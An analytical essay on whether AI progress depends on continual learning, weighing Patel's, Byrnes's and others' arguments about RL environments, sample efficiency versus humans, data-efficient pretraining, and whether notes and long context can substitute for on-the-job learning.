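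### Why pay to train each skill in advance?

Patel's December 2025 essay bases its main argument on the fact that AI companies pay suppliers to build RL environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job the way people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He is therefore puzzled by people who expect AGI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about scaling up RL.

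He quotes Millidge, who says companies have spent billions of dollars on this preparation, paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for exactly the abilities that benchmarks test. Millidge compares this to earlier expert systems, for which programmers turned specialists' knowledge into rules by hand. The need for so much expert effort suggested to him that models still lack "the critical core of learning", and he moved his own forecast slightly later.

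Patel also describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this misses why human workers are valuable, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and building a separate training process for every small task like this would never be worthwhile.

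One reply is that developers pay the cost once for all copies of a model. If an environment costs $1 million to build and a million copies use the skill it teaches, the cost is $1 per copy, which is probably less than having each copy learn the skill separately. If only ten copies ever need the skill, as might happen with recognizing macrophages on one laboratory's slides, the cost is $100,000 per copy. The reply therefore weakens the dilemma for widely shared skills, but not for skills that few copies need. Patel accepts the point for common tools but says people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge specific to one company.

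The other reply is that companies only need to prepare models for AI research, not for every job. Many copies of an automated researcher could then work out how to make machines learn efficiently. AI research is unusually well suited to this plan because much of it is code that a computer can run and test, and the companies have detailed records of their own past work and can use thousands of copies. However, they can't prepare a model in advance for what the team found out last week.

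Patel calls the plan "super implausible". People have been looking for such a learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would find it. He adds that companies don't act as if they believe in the plan, because they train models to make PowerPoint slides for consultants, a skill an automated AI researcher doesn't need.

The second objection seems weak to me, because a company that expects to automate its research in 2028 still needs revenue in 2026, and customers pay for slides. For the same reason, the dilemma proves less than Patel suggests. An environment that earns back its cost within a year is worth building even if on-the-job learning makes it obsolete the year after.

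His doubt about the automated researcher is harder to dismiss. He questions whether AI could find the missing idea, and the companies' spending doesn't show whether it could.

Patel expects human-level continual learning to take perhaps another 5 to 10 years, and AGI to arrive within a decade or two. He complains that models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Revenue is one rough measure of usefulness. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualised 8 in early 2026. This growth is evidence against Patel's complaint, though Todd doubts that Anthropic, which drove much of it, can keep growing so fast.

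### Do the skills transfer?

Much of this disagreement would go away if someone could show how much RL improves a model on tasks outside its RL training. A clean experiment would use RL to train copies of one pretrained model on one, ten and a hundred fields, with the same total compute for each copy. It would then test every copy in a field left out of all their RL training. If the copies trained on more fields did better there, or needed fewer attempts to learn something new, RL would be teaching general skills. Outsiders rarely know what a model's RL training included, so they have to rely on less direct evidence.

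Millidge now says that researchers already see this kind of generalisation from RL. He told Patel in September that he thought models were unlikely to keep excelling at benchmarks while disappointing elsewhere, though that would still be his default explanation if AI had not transformed the world by 2036. His remark carries some weight because he had argued the opposite well, but he gave no measurements to support it.

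The measured acceleration is clearest in the fields that companies trained their models for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it in three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up in the same way on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Models take that test without external tools, and recent RL has not focused on that setup. The result is consistent with RL skills transferring poorly, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison, too little to rule out an acceleration.

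Results are less encouraging on real work than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its staff give them than on METR's original tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. His method may explain part of this gap, because he converted scores on a general index of capabilities into time horizons. Some of the tasks that employees set may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could not exceed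 80%.

He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-based estimates did, which is more worrying for believers in scaling. If real tasks were harder than benchmark tasks by some constant factor, the internal horizon would be shorter but would grow at the same rate. But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned to trust the models with harder work.

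METR's new tasks test judgment more directly. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs good enough to use. A year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar" on that task, and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". No program can grade such a design, so this improvement is some of the best evidence so far that progress extends beyond work that can be checked automatically. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic disclosed whether Opus 5.5 had been trained on similar tasks.

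## Do models need far more data than people to learn?

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. The open model Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. If a word counts as one token, that is 180,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood. The ratio is 74,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 200,000 for Llama 4 Scout, which trained on 40 trillion. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would require a model trained on almost 200 trillion tokens.

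### What the ratio leaves out

The model learns far more subjects than any person does, including law, medicine, dozens of programming languages and the plots of minor novels. If it learned a thousand times as much from its training text as one person learns, the 180,000-fold gap in data would shrink to 180-fold for each thing learned. The thousand is a guess, and nobody has a good way to measure the real figure. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

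Breadth can't explain why each additional skill still takes so much data. Patel says that each skill takes hundreds of the paid experts mentioned earlier. During RL, the model then attempts each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. However, only training a skill into the weights takes this much data. In-context learning needs very few examples, so a trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once.

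The word count also omits everything a child sees. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this estimate the child has received 15 times as much data as the model. Patel estimates that a person's total sensory intake is equivalent to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the model has received between a hundred and a few thousand times as much data as the person. The two estimates are so far apart because most of what the eyes send is repetition, as when a child stares at a wall for a minute and receives 720 million bits but learns almost nothing.

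Comparing blind and sighted people is a better test than either calculation. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as smart as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, says more cautiously that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal. Blind children still learn from touch, movement and other people, but if the volume of visual data made people intelligent, blindness should lower intelligence much more than it does.

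### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A popular objection to the comparison is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts with random weights.

Prior knowledge makes a large difference. In a 2018 experiment that the LessWrong essay describes, Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. Finishing times rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Many players resorted to memorising which moves worked, much as an RL agent does. But the experiment can't separate the knowledge players had from evolution from what they had learned in childhood, and some of it, such as the fact that a key opens a door, must have been learned.

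Sutskever replies that evolution may explain sight and movement but not mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped them. On sight, he recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

The size of the genome supports his conclusion that people have a better way of learning, not just better starting knowledge. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store at most 750 megabytes at two bits each, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. People therefore can't inherit anything like a pretrained model. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings for the learning process. The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone has argued that the most important of these are the built-in goals that determine what the brain learns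 from.

But this makes the evolution objection a version of Sutskever's own claim. If people mainly inherited from evolution a learning method that fits in a fraction of 750 megabytes, then AI developers lack that method and would have to find it, though they may already have some of it. Agent57, an RL system with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari test set, including some that earlier systems could hardly play because points were so rare. It still needed far more play than a person does.

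### Would a bigger model need less data?

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so some of the gap may come from size alone. A widely used scaling law, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, makes it possible to estimate how much:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

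Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Suppose a developer splits its compute between N and D to minimize L, and then makes the model infinitely large. The term with N disappears, and the model can reach its original error with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data, or about 8.5 times less with the paper's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

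Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation shows that making models larger can't close the gap under the standard training recipe. It is weaker evidence about other recipes, because changing how a model trains changes the constants.

### How much can one graded attempt teach?

RL gives a model much less information than pretraining does, at least when the only feedback is pass or fail. If the model passes with probability *p*, the result of one attempt carries on average at most

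H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At *p* = 0.5 this is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no result can carry. At *p* = 0.01 it is about 0.08 bits, because a success carries 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries just 0.014 bits.

The model may have to write 100,000 tokens to get that result. Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that for most of a pretraining run, each token gives the model about 3 bits to learn from.

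| Feedback on 100,000 tokens | Most it can carry | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, model passes 1% of the time | 0.08 bits | 0.0000008 bits |
| Pass or fail, model passes half the time | 1 bit | 0.00001 bits |
| Ten independent tests, each passed half the time | 10 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| Next-token prediction | 300,000 bits | 3 bits |

Denser feedback helps, as the row with ten tests shows, but partial credit alone still leaves RL far behind pretraining. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score. The value functions that Sutskever favours make better use of each result but add little new information, because a system learns them from the results of earlier attempts. A teacher model that grades every token would come much closer to the density of pretraining, if a good enough teacher exists.

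A human researcher usually learns more from an experiment than whether it worked. When a training run fails, the logs show when the error started to rise and what changed just before. A model can read the same logs and reason about them in its context window, but a pass-or-fail reward adds none of that information to its weights directly.

### Why RL works anyway

RL works very well, even though these figures suggest it shouldn't. Millidge, who once agreed with Ord's reasoning, tries to explain this in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He notes that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and that large gains sometimes appear within ten steps.

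Millidge's explanation is that the few bits RL provides all bear on whether the model completes the task, while most of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of the next sentence, has little to do with that. As evidence, he says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. Ord had made a milder version of the same point, warning that his figures are upper limits and that much of the internet is of little use. Millidge calls his account speculative, but it fits the results better than a simple count of bits does.

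It also implies that RL works only when the model is already close to the skill it needs, so RL could not teach a model English from scratch. Developers therefore add "mid-training", in which the model first learns from many examples of the desired behaviour, which someone has to supply. So RL needs little data only because earlier training used so much. Millidge also wrote that RL greatly improves performance on the trained task but has little effect on others. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel two months later, that researchers were already seeing RL skills generalise.

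In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models to measure how much compute RL needs to improve a model. Letting a model use 100 times more compute while answering raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. Earlier research suggested that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, about one GPT generation, is worth a 1,000-fold increase in compute at answering time. RL needs twice as many powers of ten for the same gain, which gives Ord's estimate of a millionfold increase.

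Ord predicted in November 2025 that cheap gains from RL would end once RL had been scaled up another tenfold or hundredfold. The growth in METR's time horizons since then doesn't show whether he was right, for the reasons given earlier. His evidence comes mostly from one company and one kind of test.

### Getting more from the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to use data efficiently, because collecting more text was easier than learning more from each page. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

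The obvious response is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but that the benefit falls quickly after that. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues tested how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of data, about what Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. Under the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by using up to 30 times the standard weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and makes memorising harder. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three small models beat the best result they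 projected for a single model of any size.

They estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match all their methods combined. That figure is a projection to unlimited compute, but other results were more practical. They trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. When they continued training existing models on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

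A contest called Slowrun sets an even tighter limit of 100 million tokens, about as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) saves many copies of a model during training, trains each copy partly to imitate the one before, and learns how much weight to give each copy's predictions. Its best system did as well as the contest's baseline would with 12.9 times as much data. A plain ensemble had already reached about ten times, so the new techniques account for only part of that gain.

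None of this needed a new principle of learning. Weight decay, ensembles and training one model to imitate another are old techniques, and Kim and colleagues call their changes "simple algorithmic improvements". The evidence for one apparent exception, diffusion language models, has weakened. These models fill in hidden words rather than always predicting the next one, and several studies had found that they learn more from scarce data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both kinds of model, and the difference almost disappeared.

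Another approach is to have a model write new text based on existing text. The LessWrong essay describes work by Yang and colleagues, who trained a model to write one document from a related one, then added its output to the training data. This achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a formula to predict how far using extra compute to repeat or paraphrase text can make up for missing text.

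These gains are small next to the gap. A 12.9-fold gain would reduce a 180,000-fold gap to about 14,000-fold. The best Slowrun system answered only 49% of a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions correctly. It also went over its text 960 times, processing 96 billion tokens in total, while a child hears most sentences once. Byrnes argues that such tricks are useful to anyone short of data but somewhat irrelevant to a comparison with people. The experiments also used small models. Kim and colleagues project that their gains will persist with more data, but nobody has published a test at frontier scale.

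### What inefficiency costs in AI research

How much this matters for AI research depends on how much each trial costs. Suppose an AI system needs 100 trials to learn what a person learns from one. If each trial is a small experiment that costs $20, the total is $2,000, a negligible expense for an AI company, and the system can run the trials in parallel. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that more experiments don't require more training text, because every experiment can use the same data.

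If each trial is a three-month training run, 100 of them in a row take 25 years, so both people and AI systems have to judge full-scale runs from very little data. An AI system has some advantages, because each run produces thousands of measurements and the system could read the complete records of every run its company has done, which few people have time for. That might be enough if small experiments predict large ones well, but a system that needs many examples of success and failure at full scale won't get them.

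As with RL environments, a developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its copies. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person could then work on only one project at a time. If 180,000 copies of Qwen 3 were at work, its training text would come to 200 million tokens per copy, the same as for a person. But every copy also lacks whatever the original failed to learn.

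Forethought expects the biggest problem to come when automated research starts to succeed. Today's models understand the transformer well because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. A technique that an AI system invented last week has no such literature. The system could write a paper about it and add that to the next model's training data, but a learner that needs thousands of varied examples won't learn much from one paper. Because of this problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", AI systems could match people at today's methods and then fall behind them again on methods the systems invent.

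A company could help models learn each new technique by having AI systems write a large and varied literature about it, or by relying more on in-context learning, which already needs few examples. Forethought thinks the need for extra data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time it took. It is less confident about the period before the acceleration, when companies are still trying to automate the research. There is plenty of data on how to write code but much less on how a good researcher decides what to try next. If skills learned through RL transfer poorly, companies may have to build training data for most parts of the job, for instance by recording their own researchers' screens.

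## Can notes and long context replace learning on the job?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and write essays with him, and he rated their work 5 out of 10. His main complaint was that they never got better. His human editors became very good because they noticed small things about what he and his audience liked. A model starts each session with the same abilities it had in the last one, and rewriting its standing instructions led to far less improvement than he saw in people.

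Patel illustrates the problem with saxophone lessons. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote detailed instructions for the next student, who would try to play Charlie Parker from them without any practice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks anyone who wants to teach a model something is in this teacher's position.

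He also noticed that models do improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first four paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them, but after seeing his versions it began to make good suggestions. The model could use his feedback during the session, but it lost the improvement when the session ended. He offered an even bet that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

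### Could users simply supply more context?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a hundred hours is very little, since employers train some staff for years before those staff become profitable. He argues that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to show a model Patel's style, Patel could collect good examples and load them at the start of every session. He also doubts the saxophone analogy, because a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up more, and write programs to handle parts of the job. It can also be restarted from the same state as many times as necessary.

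This answers the complaint about writing style well, since a few examples can convey a style. It is less convincing about the saxophone. Mowshowitz says that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument almost perfectly, but the skill would be in the program and the model would be no better at music. That may not matter for AI research, since much of the work is writing programs.

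Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to using human learning as the standard. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* he compares AI developers to aircraft engineers, who got from the Wright brothers' machine to the Boeing 737 without building a bird. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, though not in the way people do, and thinks further scaling will make the difference unnoticeable. His evidence is that models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory had improved a lot. Both were true in 2025, but they don't show how far the improvement will go.

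Mowshowitz also quotes a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who agrees with Patel that learning on the job is very useful. Greenblatt guesses that people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, but he considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both.

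### How agents carry experience between sessions

By early 2026, AI products already did a version of what Mowshowitz recommends. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from that period, an agent that finishes a task usually writes short notes that every later session will load, such as a note that a company prefers to communicate in German. It also saves longer documentation to disk for later agents to look up. Programmers who use Claude often keep a short file in each project that every new agent reads first. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

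Writing a good note is hard because the model has to distinguish what it learned in this session from the knowledge a fresh copy would already have, then predict how that copy will interpret a few words. ChatGPT's memory has stored plenty of irrelevant facts. Models can also give notes too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought up an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

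Notes loaded into every session also take up space in the context window. In the essay's example, a model has a one-million-token window and reserves half for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. At only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last 500 days, and a newer model could take over the notes and compress them.

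An agent can keep far more material outside its context window and retrieve it by searching. This fails when the search finds the wrong passages, or when nothing prompts the agent to search. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) tested how much the choice of passages matters by giving models equal amounts of textbook material selected in different ways. Passages chosen with the help of the book's structure improved the models' mathematics. Random passages from the same book sometimes made no difference or lowered the scores.

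Agents can also save a skill as a program and run it again. A stored program does the same thing every time, so it avoids the risk of a later model misreading a note. This method works only for skills that someone can write as a procedure, and the program can break when the software around it changes.

When the context window fills during a long task, the agent replaces the older material with a summary. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement the two had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had the same experience and suggests writing the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do. That works if someone knows in advance which reasons will matter. Losses also build up over repeated summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance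 of surviving ten summaries.

The alternative is a context window long enough to keep everything. By early 2026 several companies offered one to two million tokens, and context lengths had been growing about thirtyfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference*. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, and counting a word as a token, two million tokens would hold everything a person hears and reads in 25 working weeks, which is close to the six months he would give his video editor. But an agent gets through text much faster than a person. Long windows also need a lot of memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read to avoid computing them again. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) explains that each user with a different long context needs a separate, large store.

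Developers could also train models to take better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes an RL scheme in which a model finishes a task and writes notes, which fresh copies then use on other tasks. Most of those tasks would be similar to the original, but about a tenth would be unrelated so that the model learns when to ignore its notes. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for long notes. The essay does not test the scheme, but the scheme uses only methods that companies already have.

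The essay also gives a reason to think notes could be enough. People can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so they have to move what they learn into long-term memory. A model whose context window never filled up during a job might not need to do this.

### Why Byrnes thinks notes are not enough

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that notes and long context windows stop a model from losing information but don't build new ways of understanding things, which he thinks a learner also has to do. He argued that a 15-year-old couldn't do the work of a 35-year-old expert from any set of notes without spending the 20 years in between, and that GPT-2 couldn't become GPT-5 however long its context window was.

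Byrnes's main argument is about imitation, which is how pretraining works. He imagines a deep Q network, an early kind of RL system, learning the Atari game *Breakout*. It starts with random weights and improves over a million steps by changing them. A developer trains a transformer to predict each move the network makes throughout this process, then fixes the transformer's weights. Byrnes agrees that the transformer could become good at playing like the network. But he argues that it wouldn't go on improving for another ten million moves, as the network would, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs.

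An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would eventually find the network's learning rule, but a real transformer can find only the closest match among the programs it can compute. Byrnes accepts, citing research, that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updating, but he doubts that it can imitate millions of steps that build on one another. He applies this argument to models trained with RL as well, because it is about what fixed weights can do.

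Several readers pointed Byrnes to experiments in which researchers had trained transformers on records of RL systems learning, and reported that the transformers then learned new tasks with fixed weights. Byrnes thinks these transformers mostly copied strategies that the RL systems had already found. He suggested testing this by ending the records while the RL system is still playing badly, and seeing whether the transformer goes on to overtake it. One reader had cited a graph as evidence that a transformer had done so, but agreed after some discussion that he had misread it.

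Another reader trained a small network to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training records covered 50 steps, but the network kept learning up to step 100. This shows that a network can pick up a learning rule by imitation and apply it for longer than its training examples lasted. But a slot-machine player needs little more than a running average for each machine, so the result is weak evidence about learning a science.

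### A model alone with the textbooks

Byrnes's best-known example is a thought experiment in which a developer removes everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, trains the model, and then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly expects that the model could not answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, or take the subject further.

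Linear algebra consists of many ideas that depend on one another, including matrices, determinants and eigenvectors. A typical sentence in the textbook connects two ideas that are new to the model. Such a sentence is also meaningless to a human student at first, but her brain changes as she studies, and after a few weeks she understands it. The model's weights don't change as it reads the textbook. The student's notes would be little use to someone who hadn't done those weeks of study, even her own earlier self.

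The technical part of the argument is that a transformer with L layers can perform at most L dependent steps in a single pass, however long the context is. Each token passes through the layers in order, and information never moves from a higher layer back to a lower one. Layer 4 can use what layer 3 produced for any earlier token, but not what layer 7 produced. A model that already has matrices and matrix multiplication in its weights can start from there, but one that has only the textbook in its context must build each idea from the one before it within L layers, then do the same again for the next token it writes.

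A commenter who debated this with Byrnes at length replied that written reasoning removes the limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out up to L × T dependent steps. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is up to a million steps. However, only the choice of token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. When processing later tokens, the model can still use those activations directly, but only in layers higher than the one that produced them.

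The commenter also argued that stored activations can work somewhat like new weights. Suppose the model writes a clear explanation of what a matrix is. When its early layers process that explanation, they may form a compact representation of the idea, which the model can use at every later token. The later calculation is much the same whether a useful number comes from the weights or from stored activations.

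In some architectures the resemblance is very close. *Continual Learning and Memory (2)* describes models with linear attention, which keep a memory S of fixed size instead of a record for every token. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and the model adjusts S so that the key will recall the value. With single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, the rule is

S_new = S_old + βk(v − kS_old)

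where β sets the size of the step. The part in brackets is the memory's current error, and the rule amounts to one step of gradient descent, the method that developers use to train weights. If k = 1, v = 4, β = 0.5 and S starts at 0, seeing the same pair twice moves S to 2 and then to 3. Versions of this rule run in models such as Kimi and Qwen3-Next. Hazy Research has shown that developers can also train the stored activations of an ordinary transformer on a long document in advance, much as they would train weights.

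Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough memory could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doubts that training would ever find such a solution or that it would run at a reasonable cost. He regards written reasoning as more textbook material. He argues that the model processes the books and its own notes with the same unchanged weights on each pass, so if the ideas were nonsense to it before, its notes about them will be nonsense too. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

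The commenter agreed that current models would probably fail the test but thought a near-future model might pass. RL could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, for trying several of them, and for noticing when it hasn't understood. The commenter expected this to be messy and very inefficient, but pointed out that people took a long time to develop linear algebra too.

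Neither of them disputes the figure of L × T, but they disagree about how many layers a model needs to use an idea that it has only read about. Suppose that understanding eigenvectors requires ten earlier ideas, and that a model needs 15 layers to make sense of each one from the textbook. It would need 150 layers, so a model with 100 would fail. If a better explanation reduced this to 5 layers per idea, 50 layers would be enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

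Byrnes's claim that no text could be enough seems too strong, because a model doesn't have to understand the whole subject in a single pass. It can look up a definition, apply it once, write down the result and continue from there. Byrnes compares this to simulating a computer without understanding what it is doing. A model could probably solve exercises this way, though coming up with new mathematics would be slow.

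### Experiments that come close

Byrnes wrote that nobody had done the linear algebra experiment, but several groups have tried something related. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the closest match, a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931. The researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in its context and asked it to write new ones. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, talkie and smaller versions of it solved far fewer than similar models trained on the web. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

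Byrnes would predict this result, although scores rose slowly but steadily as the models got bigger. Some later text had leaked into the training data, and talkie showed a little knowledge of the United Nations, but any leak should have raised its scores, so it can't explain the poor result. However, the test gave talkie only a handful of Python functions, which is much less than a textbook, and a person from 1930 might not have got far with them either. Talkie is also a small model without the RL training in long reasoning that the commenter was relying on.

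*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested a much simpler idea, the number zero. The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2 on sums that never used zero as a number, though the digit could appear in answers such as 10. The models then failed on sums with zero, but they had no such trouble when the researchers held out other digits. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models that had first learned English needed about half as many examples. The result fits Byrnes's view that new concepts have to go into the weights. However, these models were thousands of times smaller than current ones, and nobody gave them an explanation of zero to read.

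*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models in a more practical way. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone service. The documents averaged about 10,000 tokens. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the document, a model solved less than 1%, so the models were learning something from what they read. They did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to find a pattern in experimental data or work inside a simulated environment. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

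A model can understand a document and still score low on CL-bench, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, and tasks have about 17 requirements on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. Many of the requirements concerned rules specific to the document. One document required the answer to include a specific warning whenever an event number was missing from a log, so a model that found the gap but left out the warning failed the task.

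Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods for retrieving passages, reflecting on answers or checking them, and none improved the score by more than a percentage point. Asking the model to list the document's rules before answering and then check its draft against the list raised the score to 28.14%. The lists covered 94.4% of the rules the graders looked for, so the model could usually find the rules when asked, but often didn't apply them.

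Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near misses, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.1 failed about 1,470 tasks and missed exactly one requirement on 281 of them, roughly a fifth. On average, it missed more than a third of the requirements in each failed task. Most of the documents combine familiar ideas in new ways. For example, an invented legal system still has courts and precedents. CL-bench therefore shows that models in 2025 were unreliable at following new rules, but leaves open whether they could learn a subject built from concepts that were new to them.

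### Does AI research need a new linear algebra?

Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, AI research may not require learning a whole new body of concepts on the job, as the commenter also argued. Models have already learned the well-developed concepts of statistics, machine learning and performance engineering in training, and many improvements to AI would add few new ones. Kim and colleagues, for example, improved data efficiency with familiar techniques.

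Byrnes's comments on programming also support this. He thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could complete METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new, by combining things they already knew. If models now finish week-long tasks in the same way, combining existing knowledge is enough for much technical work. Byrnes tells readers not to conclude from his argument that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

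Greenblatt made a similar observation in his 2025 reply to Patel. He thought that something other than the inability to learn on the job held models back on most useful tasks. They couldn't match a programmer given three hours, usually because they got confused or worked badly as agents. Judging by METR's results, companies have since fixed much of this, so the inability to learn on the job may limit models more now.

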